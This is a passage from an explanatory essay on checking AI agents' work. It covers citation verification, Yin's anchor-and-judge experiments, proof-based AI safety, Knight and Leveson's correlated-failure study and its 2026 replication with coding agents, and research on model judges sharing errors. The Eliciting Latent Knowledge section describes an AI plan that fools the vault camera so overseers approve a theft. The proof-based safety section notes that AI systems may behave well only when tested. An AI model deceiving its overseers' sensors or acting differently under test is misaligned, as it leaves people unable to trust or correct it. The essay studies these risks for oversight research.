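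Claims of completeness are hard to check for the same reason. One of Yin's maths problems had two solutions, a = 0 and a = 2, and the model proposed only a = 2. Substituting 2 into the problem confirmed that it was a solution, but substitution can't reveal a solution that the model didn't propose. A program that solved the equation and compared the full set of solutions with the model's answer found the missing one.

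An agent's stated reason for a choice is a report about its own processing, and a log of its actions can't confirm it. But the user can test some of its consequences. If an agent says it chose a software library for its speed, the user can rerun the job with the speed figures swapped. If the agent picks the same library again and still cites speed, the explanation is doubtful. If it switches, speed probably mattered, though other things may have too.

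A forecast can be checked when its date arrives, but that is usually too late for the decision. A simulated holiday rush can test a web shop beforehand, but only under the traffic someone thought to simulate. For quality, a rule can settle the measurable parts and a person can judge the rest. Yin describes a program that checks the size, resolution and colours of designs before printing, while human reviewers decide whether they look good. The program doesn't count a skipped check as a pass.

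### Citations

Checking a cited claim involves several kinds of question. Ordinary software can check whether the cited document exists, whether its title and date match, whether the publisher has retracted it, and whether a quotation appears in it word for word. But judging whether the document supports the claim requires understanding what both mean.

Suppose an agent claims that a drug saves lives and quotes a medical paper: "the drug reduced deaths". The paper exists and contains those exact words, so the citation passes every check. But the full sentence is "We found no evidence that the drug reduced deaths", which doesn't support the claim. Checking whole sentences would catch this error, but it would miss a case where the next sentence limits the result to mice.

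A 2026 proposal would divide citation checking among software, a model and people. Software first removes citations that fail a definite rule and retrieves the cited passages. A model then judges only whether each passage supports its claim, and people handle the difficult or high-stakes cases. The system labels citations it can't settle "unresolved" instead of passing them.

A small simulation accompanied the proposal. Its checker gave each citation 100 points and took points off for old sources, suspicious web domains and wording typical of conspiracy theories. In the first run, it accepted all 100 genuine citations from established sources. In the second, about 48 citations were genuine and 52 were fabricated or conspiratorial. The checker rejected 19 of the bad citations and none of the genuine ones, so 33 bad ones passed. About 41% of the 81 citations that passed were bad, compared with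 52% if there had been no checker.

The simulation shows that a rule can be right every time it rejects a citation, even though passing the rule is almost no evidence that a citation is good. The simulation is weak evidence about how well rules work in general, because the bad citations were handmade and the rules targeted obvious signs of misinformation. It also didn't test the most promising part of the proposal, which is finding the source and comparing the quotation with it. The checker examined only how a citation looked, but a lookup should easily catch many invented sources. Even with a perfect lookup, a reader or a model would still have to judge whether the source supports the claim.

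### Statements written by the model under test

Every check tests a statement, and in AI systems the model under test often supplies that statement. Yin calls the source of this standard the "anchor" and whatever applies it the "judge".

In Yin's main experiment, a language model split maths problems into smaller ones, solved them, and combined the results, while an ordinary algebra program checked the work. The algebra program had passed all 42 of its own tests. Yet on a set of 20 problems the whole system got 16, 15 and 13 right in three runs, while a plain language model got all 20 right every time. Yin found several ways for a strict checker to be useless:

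- the model split a problem wrongly, so the program checked answers to the wrong questions
- the model introduced an error while combining the results, and the program never saw the final answer
- the model wrote the condition to be checked, and the program faithfully tested a condition that might be wrong

Adding a checker for the condition doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to write that checker's condition too. Yin calls this regress "trust recursion". It also arises with a proof assistant if a model writes the formal statement to be proved. According to Yin, the regress can stop at a formal system that settles the question by fixed rules, at a definition, or at an agreed standard such as a unit of measurement. For the web shop, it stops with the owner, who decides who should be able to log in.

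An external check can be quite simple. In another of Yin's experiments, a model diagnosed invented medical cases, and a fixed rule flagged confident diagnoses made without enough information, such as laboratory results. After some tuning, the rule caught all three overconfident diagnoses, including one that a human reviewer had missed, and raised no false alarms. Three cases are far too few to estimate a rate.

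Yin claims that every failure in the study came from the anchor rather than the judge, which fits the maths experiment well but not all the other results. When Yin gave the monitor for malicious instructions a better way of representing the meaning of text, it caught 75% of the weaker attacks without more false alarms. It was still comparing responses with the same kind of baseline, so its earlier misses seem to have come from the judge. Wang and colleagues' model judge is a clearer example, because it rewarded self-praise until they told it not to, even though the scoring criteria stayed the same.

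The claim is also partly a matter of definition. Most people would probably call a program that substitutes one value a weaker judge than one that solves the whole equation, but Yin attributes the difference to the anchor. AI raters that applied Yin's classification without seeing the original answers agreed with those answers only moderately, scoring between 0.43 and 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experiments were small and used one family of models, but they do support the narrower conclusion that improving the judge can't repair a wrong statement.

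### When every measurement looks right

Even a well-chosen standard fails if the measurements are false. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for people to follow. For each plan, the system predicts what the vault's camera would show, and people choose a plan by looking at this footage. One plan lets a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted footage looks perfect, so people approve the plan. But the system may well represent the theft internally, because it predicts the footage by modeling what happens in the vault.

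Training the model to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" is one remedy, but a perfect training score can't show what the model has learned to report. It might report what its own calculations imply, or what a person watching the footage would conclude. People can supply correct answers for training only in cases they understand, and in those cases both kinds of report would match the correct answers. The reports would differ only when the sensors fool people, and in those cases nobody can supply the right answer.

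More cameras would help against simple tricks, but a sufficiently capable system could find a plan that fools all of them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider a series of cleverer training methods and describe how each could fail. They wanted a method that works in the worst case, so their counterexamples don't show that any of these methods would usually fail.

The owner of the web shop is in a much better position, because the agent can't reach the bank's records. As agents gain access and skill, fewer measurements will be out of their reach. Researchers might then have to look inside the model for what the sensors miss. Yin leaves open whether looking there would catch the instructions that the output monitor missed.

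### Proof-based AI safety

Some researchers want formal proofs to cover what AI systems do to the world as well as how their software runs. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argue that even a superintelligent system can't do what is provably impossible. They propose computer chips that run only programs with a proof of safety, and DNA-synthesis machines that refuse any job without one. This is proof-carrying code extended to the physical world. David Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, list three parts that such a scheme needs:

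- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which provides a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model

One argument for using proofs is that tests can miss dangerous behaviour. An attacker may find a dangerous input that the testers missed, and an AI system might recognise a test and behave well only during it. A proof covers every input allowed by the model it uses.

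Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that nobody can build the world models. To prove a DNA sequence harmless, one would have to predict what it does in a human body. A leading simulation from 2022 covered 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data are missing too. Researchers at Google needed 1.4 petabytes to map one cubic millimetre of a human brain, about a millionth of the whole. Dickson expected AI to help with finding proofs, but saw little sign that it would soon supply the models. Even with a valid proof, the owner of a DNA-synthesis machine would have to know that the proof describes that particular machine.

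Dickson uses the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, as an example of what verification does achieve. Its engineers used formal methods to rule out design errors in part of the landing system, but proved nothing about the landing itself. In one analysis of past Mars missions, software accounted for about 20% of the risk of failure, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

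Omohundro replied that engineers don't have to analyse arbitrary systems, because they can design systems whose safety they can prove. This is a good answer for software, for the same reason that Rice's theorem is no obstacle to a user who can insist on a proof. Omohundro also argued that physicists already have complete laws for everyday conditions. This helps much less, because knowing the laws doesn't give anyone a workable calculation of how a virus affects a body.

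Another participant in that discussion said that proving a program withstands attacks requires a model of that program, while proving it never harms anything else requires a model of everything else, including the undiscovered bugs in other people's database servers.

Dickson asks for more than some safety proofs need, because a proof can use a cautious limit instead of an exact prediction. If a DNA-synthesis machine is meant to make only sequences on an approved list, engineers could try to prove that its software never departs from the list, without simulating a human body. Biologists would still have to find out by experiment whether everything on the list is harmless.

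The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple set up at ARIA, a British research funding agency. When it began in 2024, it aimed to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so the programme dropped its plan to fund specialised AI and put more into tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple also expects proof checkers to be useful in training, because they are much harder to game than tests.

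In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 plan, Ammann treats timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely and starts with cybersecurity. The plan builds on an American military research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including attacks on a helicopter with people aboard. Critics mostly accept this use of proof. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, supports using AI to write verified software but denies that this can substitute for other work on AI safety.

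The optimists were right that general AI would soon take over much of the work of proving things, but they haven't answered the objection about modelling biology or human behaviour. Ammann still hopes to move on to power grids and medical devices, with guarantees that hold relative to a formal model. According to the plan, as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine closely. The plan also describes as unsolved Dickson's question of how someone who receives a proof can know that it is about the system they are using.

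## Why independent checkers make the same mistakes

Most agent reports come without a formal proof, so users often ask another model to review the work, or to do the same job separately so they can compare the results. Simple probability explains why two models often make the same mistake even when they never communicate, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

### What a second opinion is worth

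Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time and a checker accepts 95% of its right answers. How far the user can trust an accepted answer then depends on the checker's false acceptance rate, f. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 85.5 of the 90 right ones and 10f of the 10 wrong ones, so

share of accepted answers that are wrong = 10f / (85.5 + 10f)

| Share of errors the checker passes (f) | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are wrong |
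|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.5 | 1 | 1.2% |
| 60% | 85.5 | 6 | 6.6% |
| 95% | 85.5 | 9.5 | 10% |

Without a checker, 10% of the answers would be wrong. A checker that passes 60% of errors removes only about a third of that risk, and more than half of its rejections are false alarms, since it rejects 4.5 right answers for every 4 wrong ones. A checker that passes 95% of errors removes none of the risk, even though it agrees with the agent 95% of the time.

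Adding a second checker that also passes 10% of errors helps only if it catches some of the errors the first one misses. If the two miss errors independently, only 1% of errors get past both, and about 0.1% of the answers that both accept are wrong. If they miss the same errors, about 1.2% of the accepted answers are wrong, the same as with one checker.

Users rarely know which case they are in, and f may be far higher than measured if the checker's training resembles the agent's.

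### Hard inputs are hard for everyone

Checkers don't need similar training to share errors. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how programs can fail together even when their authors never had any contact. They imagine a large population of programmers, each of whom could write a version of the same program. For every input x, let θ(x) be the share of versions that fail on x, which is also the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on it. Inputs arrive at random, in whatever proportions they occur in real use. A randomly chosen version then fails on a random input with probability

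p = E[θ]

where E means the average over inputs.

Now choose two versions at random. On one particular input x, nothing links their authors' choices, so both versions fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

The last step uses the definition of variance, Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])². If the two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail would be p². Variance is never negative, and here it is zero only if θ is the same for practically every input. So unless all inputs are equally hard, the versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

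The difference can be very large. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each version fails on a hard input with probability θ = 0.5, and no version fails on the other 99%. A single version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together with probability 0.005² = 0.000025, or once in 40,000 inputs. The true probability is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, or once in 400. If the first version fails, the input must be hard, so the second version's chance of failing rises from 0.5% to 50%.

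The login request with no password field could be one of the web shop's hard inputs. If half the models that could write the login code fail to handle this case, a second model that handles 99.5% of requests correctly still has a 50% chance of getting it wrong when the agent does. If the only possible answers are to let the customer in or not, two wrong answers always match, so comparing them can't expose the error.

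Eckhardt and Lee point out that rare failures are not necessarily independent. Independence depends on how evenly the failures are spread across inputs. In their example, two coins each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Both coins land tails 26% of the time, barely more than the 25% expected if they were independent. Programs that failed this often would be useless, even though their failures would be nearly independent. When excellent programs fail only on a few hard inputs, their failures can be far from independent.

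The formula gives an average over all possible pairs, so a particular pair may do better. Two versions might each have a fault and still never fail on the same input. A user who has only those two versions usually can't tell whether they ever fail on the same input.

### What a majority vote removes

With three versions, a system can use whatever output at least two of them agree on. On an input where each version fails with probability θ, most of the trio fails with probability 3θ² − 2θ³:

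| Chance that one version fails | Chance that most of three fail | As the number of versions grows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.028 | falls towards 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.216 | falls towards 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | stays at 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | rises towards 1 |

Voting therefore removes mistakes that most versions avoid, but makes mistakes that most versions share more likely. In the example with 1% hard inputs, a vote of three fails exactly as often as a single version.

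Eckhardt and Lee also worked through a more favourable case, in which a version fails on average twice in 10,000 inputs and no input causes more than 10% of versions to fail. Five versions and a vote would fail about a hundred times less often than one version. If the versions failed independently, they would fail more than a hundred thousand times less often than one version. A designer would need seventeen versions to get below one failure in a billion, but would order only five if they assumed independence.

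If some inputs make more than half of all versions fail, adding versions won't help with those inputs. As versions are added, the failure rate of the majority vote levels off at roughly the share of such inputs. In some cases it falls and then rises again before leveling off.

### Deliberately different methods

The two versions so far came from the same population of programmers. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens when they come from different ones, for example because the teams have to use different methods. Each method A and B then has its own function θ, and

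P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance at the end is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, if those inputs tend to be easy for the other method. Littlewood concluded in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that forced diversity can in theory do better than independence.

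Suppose 1% of inputs are hard for each method, again with θ = 0.5. If the same inputs are hard for both, the two versions fail together with probability 0.0025, as before. If none of the hard inputs overlap, the versions never fail together. The probability of failing together matches independence when 1% of the inputs that are hard for A are also hard for B, so the versions do better than independence only if the overlap is smaller than that. Two language models are unlikely to differ that much. A language model and a file-comparison program might, because a convincing explanation from the agent doesn't make the comparison harder. But mechanical checkers can share errors too, and two proof checkers have failed on the same false proof.

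It is also hard to measure how often two particular versions fail on the same inputs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, concluded that diversity clearly improves reliability, but that experts disagreed about how much, and that any particular system remained difficult to evaluate. If two versions fail together once in a million inputs, measuring that rate takes several million tests with known answers.

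### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers relied on separately written programs to fail independently before anyone had properly tested whether they do. In N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in the 1970s, several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority's output. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 ran two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if they disagreed. Swedish State Railways ran two programs in Gothenburg and switched the signals to red when their results differed. Some advocates suggested buying versions from hobbyists by mail order, because they expected the vote to make up for faults in individual versions.

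*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first large test of whether separately written programs fail independently. At the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine, 27 students each wrote a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor, based on fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size. Researchers had already used an earlier version of the specification and removed its ambiguities. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other.

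Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, because a common set would have filtered out the same mistakes from all of them. They then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared every result with a well-tested reference program. A program failed if any of its 241 yes-or-no outputs was wrong.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. Yet two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If their failures had been independent, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such cases. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

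The common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but the specification required rounding to six digits, so borderline cases came out wrong. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, other students forgot that the angle between them can be either 0 or 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and a second program fail 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

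Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and a trio on 0.004%, about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the trio's rate would have been about 0.0001%.

### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, objected that the experiment had not tested N-version programming as it should be done. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

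Critics complained that the students had worked casually and that 200 tests were far too few. The reply was that the students had also tested their own programs, that the 200 tests only screened programs for the experiment, and that the programs failed less often than those in the critics' own published studies. A separate study by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson also found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that make programs fail together. This would make sense if test writers overlook the same cases as programmers.

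The critics also thought Knight and Leveson's task was too small to allow much diversity, because its specification ran to six pages and their own ran to 64. Knight and Leveson replied that their specification was short because it left out all guidance on how to solve the problem. The longer specification prescribed algorithms, so the programs written from it hardly differed in design. Similarly, if an agent gives a second model its own detailed plan and asks for an independent solution, that solution could have much the same design as the agent's.

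Counting identical faults doesn't test whether programs fail independently. Avizienis and Lyu relied on such a count when they said a newer experiment at their university had produced different results from Knight and Leveson's, because only one pair of identical faults turned up among the 82 removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson had found that many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. Two programmers can make different mistakes on the same hard input, and a vote then has no correct majority.

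Joseph argued more convincingly that if most versions fail but give different wrong outputs, the system can detect the disagreement and avoid acting on a wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has also failed if it gives no output when it should, which is true of an aircraft in flight. But for someone checking an agent's work, a disagreement is much less harmful than a shared wrong answer, because it shows where to look.

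The strongest reply was *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. A team led by NASA's David Eckhardt, and including Kelly, used 921,000 inputs to test 20 programs written at four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, the programs again did not fail independently.

### The same task, forty years later

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in June 2026 with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) running 23 models from several developers. Each model tried to write the program once each in Python, Rust and Pascal, for 69 attempts in all. Forty-eight attempts passed the 200 screening tests. Of the rest, twelve never produced the required program, five crashed and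 four gave wrong output.

On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The excess looks smaller than in 1986, but this statistic counts an input once however many programs fail on it. The excess was much larger within each language. For example, Rust programs failed together on 419 inputs, compared with only five expected.

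Using a different language or agent system didn't reliably produce different failures. In 146 pairs, the programs were written in different languages and both had failures; in 81 of those pairs, they failed on exactly the same inputs. The same was true of 87 of 158 pairs from different agent systems. Codex was the exception because none of its admitted programs failed.

Most of the joint failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) almost form a straight line. A circle of radius 5 around (5, 0) contains all three, but the circle that passes through them has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, a program with this mistake wrongly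 outputs that the points don't fit.

Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation is hard to accept for the circle conditions, because the specification asks clearly enough whether the points can be "contained within or on a circle". It is more convincing for another fault, which affected programs written by one of the Gemini models, because the specification allows two ways of measuring an angle that can give different results after rounding. This fault closely resembles the students' trouble with cosines.

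A program counted as failing when it disagreed with a reference program that the researchers wrote. If the reference were wrong about the circles, the failing programs would be right, but the programs that agreed with the reference would share its mistake, so there would still be a shared error.

### Which failures the vote removed

Ron and colleagues also took a majority vote in every possible trio of the 48 programs, 17,296 in all. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. Of the single programs, 56% never failed, compared with 68% of the trios, but the worst trio still failed 419 times.

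The published counts fit a simple pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. A trio would then fail on all 419 if it contained at least two of those 18 programs, as 5,406 of the 17,296 trios do. The average over all trios would be 131 failures, which matches what Ron and colleagues measured.

Voting did remove failures that only one program made. The program with 10,469 failures produced more than half of all the failures in the experiment, and about 10,000 of them were on inputs that every other program handled correctly. Any two other programs would outvote it on those inputs. But a user could get most of the same benefit by finding and discarding this program. Without it, the average number of failures for a single program falls from 387 to 173, and voting among the remaining programs lowers that only to about 123.

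A vote of all 48 programs would have been right on the 419 inputs, because 30 programs handled them correctly. A user with three programs can't know whether most of the programs that models might write would make the same mistake. If 30 of the 48 had confused the circles, a bigger vote would have been more likely to give the wrong answer.

### What one task cannot show

Testing on a million inputs shows precisely how often the programs fail together on this task, but gives little evidence about other tasks. If the specification had left out the two circle conditions, only about ten of the 429 joint failures would have remained, and the agents would have looked almost independent. A few more conditions as tricky as those would have made them look much less independent. Knight and Leveson warned in 1986 that their result might not extend to other programs, and repeating the experiment on the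 same task can't show whether it does.

Ron and colleagues also collected only one program from each combination of agent system, model and language, so their experiment can't show whether a model makes the circle mistake every time or happened to make it once. It can't separate the difficulty of the geometry from what the models have in common either. The students made shared mistakes without any shared training data, so difficulty alone can cause them. But the models were probably trained on many of the same explanations of how to find a circle through three points.

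Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues cover far more tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (July 2026). They had twelve models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three styles of prompt, including one that asked for an unconventional solution. They collected five programs for each combination, discarded those that failed three basic tests, and compared which of the remaining tests each program failed.

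On average, about 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance predicts. On extreme inputs, such as the largest ones a problem allows, the figure was 72%. Voting among three programs raised average reliability only from 0.88 to 0.90, and voting among five raised it to 0.91. These gains were less than half of what independent failures would have brought.

The choice of models mattered most. When all three programs came from the same model, voting achieved 27% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently, compared with 44% for a mixture of models. Mixing languages helped less, and changing the prompt made hardly any difference. The pair of models with the least similar failures, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% with three programs and 69% with five.

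The best single model, GPT-OSS, reached a reliability of 0.98 without voting, while the best combination of two models reached 0.97. A weaker partner often fails on the same inputs as the stronger model, and it can outvote the stronger model on inputs that model gets right. But a user may not know in advance which model is best for a task.

Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. In one problem, which asked whether values on a grid were connected, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failure. Most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Two checkers can therefore look independent because they fail on different tests, even though they misunderstand the problem in the same way.

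The study left out problems that nearly all or almost none of the programs could solve, so its figures describe tasks of medium difficulty. It also left out the largest models of its time. The stronger models it did include had more distinctive failures than the weaker ones, but different programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together. The study's measure of independence also treats all tests of the same kind as equally hard, while Eckhardt and Lee's formula shows that uneven difficulty alone would produce some of the overlap in failures. The overlap is therefore not a pure measure of what the models have in common, though this makes no difference to a user who wants to know whether voting works.

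In all of these experiments, the versions were programs that solved the problem from scratch. A model that judges a finished answer does a different task, and may share more or fewer of the producer's mistakes.

### Writing the specification twice

Models also make shared errors when they write specifications. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked a model thirty times for a formal specification of a simple task: find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is none. Five specifications were right, but eight made the same mistake of allowing a program to return −1 even when such a position exists. Choosing the most common specification would therefore have selected a wrong one.

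In October 2026 they reported a way to force more variety, close to Littlewood and Miller's idea of deliberately different methods. Their software cuts ten sample specifications of a task into fragments, which become the building blocks of a new formal language. It then cuts the same samples in different places to make a second language, so that no sample has the same structure in both. The model writes the specification from scratch in each language. The system accepts a specification only if a solver, a program that proves or refutes logical statements, proves it equivalent to one written in the other language.

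Dai and colleagues tested this on two collections of programming tasks with two small models, running one of the models both with and without extended reasoning. They counted a specification as correct if it allowed the right outputs in their tests and ruled out the wrong outputs of programs that were faulty by design or by accident. Depending on the model and the collection, 50% to 81% of the accepted specifications were correct, compared with 28% to 70% when they chose the most common specification.

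The two new languages made shared errors less common but did not eliminate them. When both specifications were wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time if the model wrote them in an ordinary formal language, and 21.9% if it wrote them in the two new languages. On the harder collection, the figure fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. When Dai and colleagues used two languages without forcing their structures to differ, the share of correct specifications fell by about 15% in relative terms, so the forced difference seems to matter.

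Part of the improvement probably comes from accepting fewer specifications. The method accepted one for only 30% of the easier tasks and 9% of the harder ones, while choosing the most common specification gave an answer for 73% and 49%. This caution was mostly justified, because the model's initial samples contained a correct specification for just 39% of the easier tasks and 13% of the harder ones. For verifying an agent's code, an "unresolved" result is much safer than a wrong specification.

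Most of the wrong specifications that still got through came from tasks where none of the initial samples was correct. The two languages differ in structure, but both come from the same model's samples, so a misunderstanding shared by all the samples can survive in both.

Disagreement between the languages can also be informative. One task asked whether a word, or any rotation of it, appears inside another word, but didn't specify the answer for an empty word. Of the 22 valid specifications the model wrote in the ordinary way, 13 required "true" for an empty word and only two required "false", so a vote would have produced "true". In one of the new languages, all ten specifications required "true", but in the other, eight out of ten required "false". The model was mostly consistent within each language, and only the comparison revealed that the task description had left the empty-word case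 for the user to decide.

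## Experiments in which one model checks another

A model that judges a finished answer only has to find errors, not solve the problem from scratch, so it might catch mistakes that it would have made itself. In experiments, some judges do this well, while others do little better than chance.

### Judging proofs and judging code

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 29 models as judges of mathematical proofs. Three leading models of the time wrote 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, and human experts spent more than 500 hours marking the solutions' 1,860 steps. A step counted as correct only if it was properly justified and didn't rest on an earlier mistake.

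The best judge, GPT-5, reached a balanced accuracy of 86.5%. This is the average of the share of correct steps that a judge accepts and the share of incorrect steps that it rejects, so a judge that accepts everything scores 50%. GPT-4.1 scored 56% and Llama 3.3 54%, because they marked nearly every step as correct. In one case, a judge accepted a general claim that the solution had proved for only one value.

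The three models that wrote the solutions also judged their own. They usually judged a larger share of the steps accurately than they had got right when writing. Accepting every step would only have matched a model's success rate in writing, so checking olympiad proofs seems easier than producing them. More thinking time also helped judges, but a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgments by one model did not. Pandit and colleagues suggest that voting didn't help because a proof has to be read in order. The quick judgments may also have missed mostly the same errors.

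Much newer models did far worse at judging code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, review finished changes to real software projects without knowing who wrote them. Each model reviewed 2,180 changes. Half were wrong, and each wrong change had a correct counterpart by the same author for the same request. Hidden tests from the projects' developers determined which changes were correct.

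The reviewers were right 53% of the time. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong changes, while the three OpenAI models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The best reviewer accepted correct changes only about 15 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Suppose an agent gets half its changes right, and a reviewer accepts 95% of the correct ones and 80% of the wrong ones. Then 54% of the accepted changes are correct, compared with 50% without a reviewer.

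These mistakes were hard to catch. The agent that wrote each wrong change had submitted it as finished, often after its own tests passed, so the obvious errors were already gone. Whether a change is correct also depends on how it behaves with the rest of the project, whereas a proof contains most of what a judge needs. Models wrote the requests from the hidden tests, and other models audited them, but no human did, so some "errors" may come from requirements that the requests didn't make clear. Still, a user who asks a second agent to review work that the first has declared finished needs it to catch much the same kind of mistake.

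### Measuring how similar two models are

The value of a second model also depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Counting how often two models agree is a poor way to find out, because accurate models agree on every question that they both get right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance:

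similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their mistakes were unrelated.

Take 100 yes-or-no questions and two models that each get 90 right. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on about 81 questions and both wrong on about one, so chance agreement is 0.82. Suppose they actually agree on 94 questions. Then

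similarity = (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.67

These two models share seven of their ten mistakes, while chance predicts one. Two models that each get only 50 of 100 questions right would agree on 50 by chance, so agreeing on 94 would give them a similarity of 0.88. A score of 0 means two models agree exactly as often as chance predicts, and a negative score means they agree less often.

For multiple-choice questions, Goel and colleagues count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Their measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option. If one model is 51% sure of "yes" and another is 49% sure, the measure treats them as nearly alike, although a simple count would record opposite answers.

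### Higher marks for similar models

Goel and colleagues used this measure to study judges. They had 39 models answer 8,707 exam questions in their own words, and nine judges marked the answers without an answer key. The 39 models also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, which provided a measure of each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice test, with 51% right against 41%. Across all the models, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and its marks averaged 0.84. Accuracy explains some of this correlation, because accurate models resemble good judges and also earn higher marks. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between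 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Barring a judge from marking models from its own family doesn't remove the bias, because similar models from other developers also benefit.

A judge model may overrate another model because the two make the same mistakes, rather than because of taste. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the effect of using a judge's own answers as the answer key. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a weaker model gets 60 of those 80 right and none of the other 20. If the two models give the same wrong answer on 12 of the other 20, the judge marks 72 of the weaker model's answers as correct, when only 60 are. A perfect model would score only 80, because the judge would reject its right answers to the 20 questions the judge got wrong.

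Judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. Someone using a judge to compare a new, better model with an old one could therefore miss much of the improvement.

### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Kim and colleagues also measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In test results from 71 models, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong options at random. In results from 349 models on questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. Pairs of accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

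Random picking is an easy standard to exceed, because test writers deliberately include tempting wrong options, and people would often fall for the same ones. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and the trend was stronger among models with further training to follow instructions. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole trend.

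Those models date from 2025 or earlier. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three more recent ones, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on 400 pairs of answers with known winners. Each picked the better answer 91% to 93% of the time. But the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, Hossain and colleagues estimate

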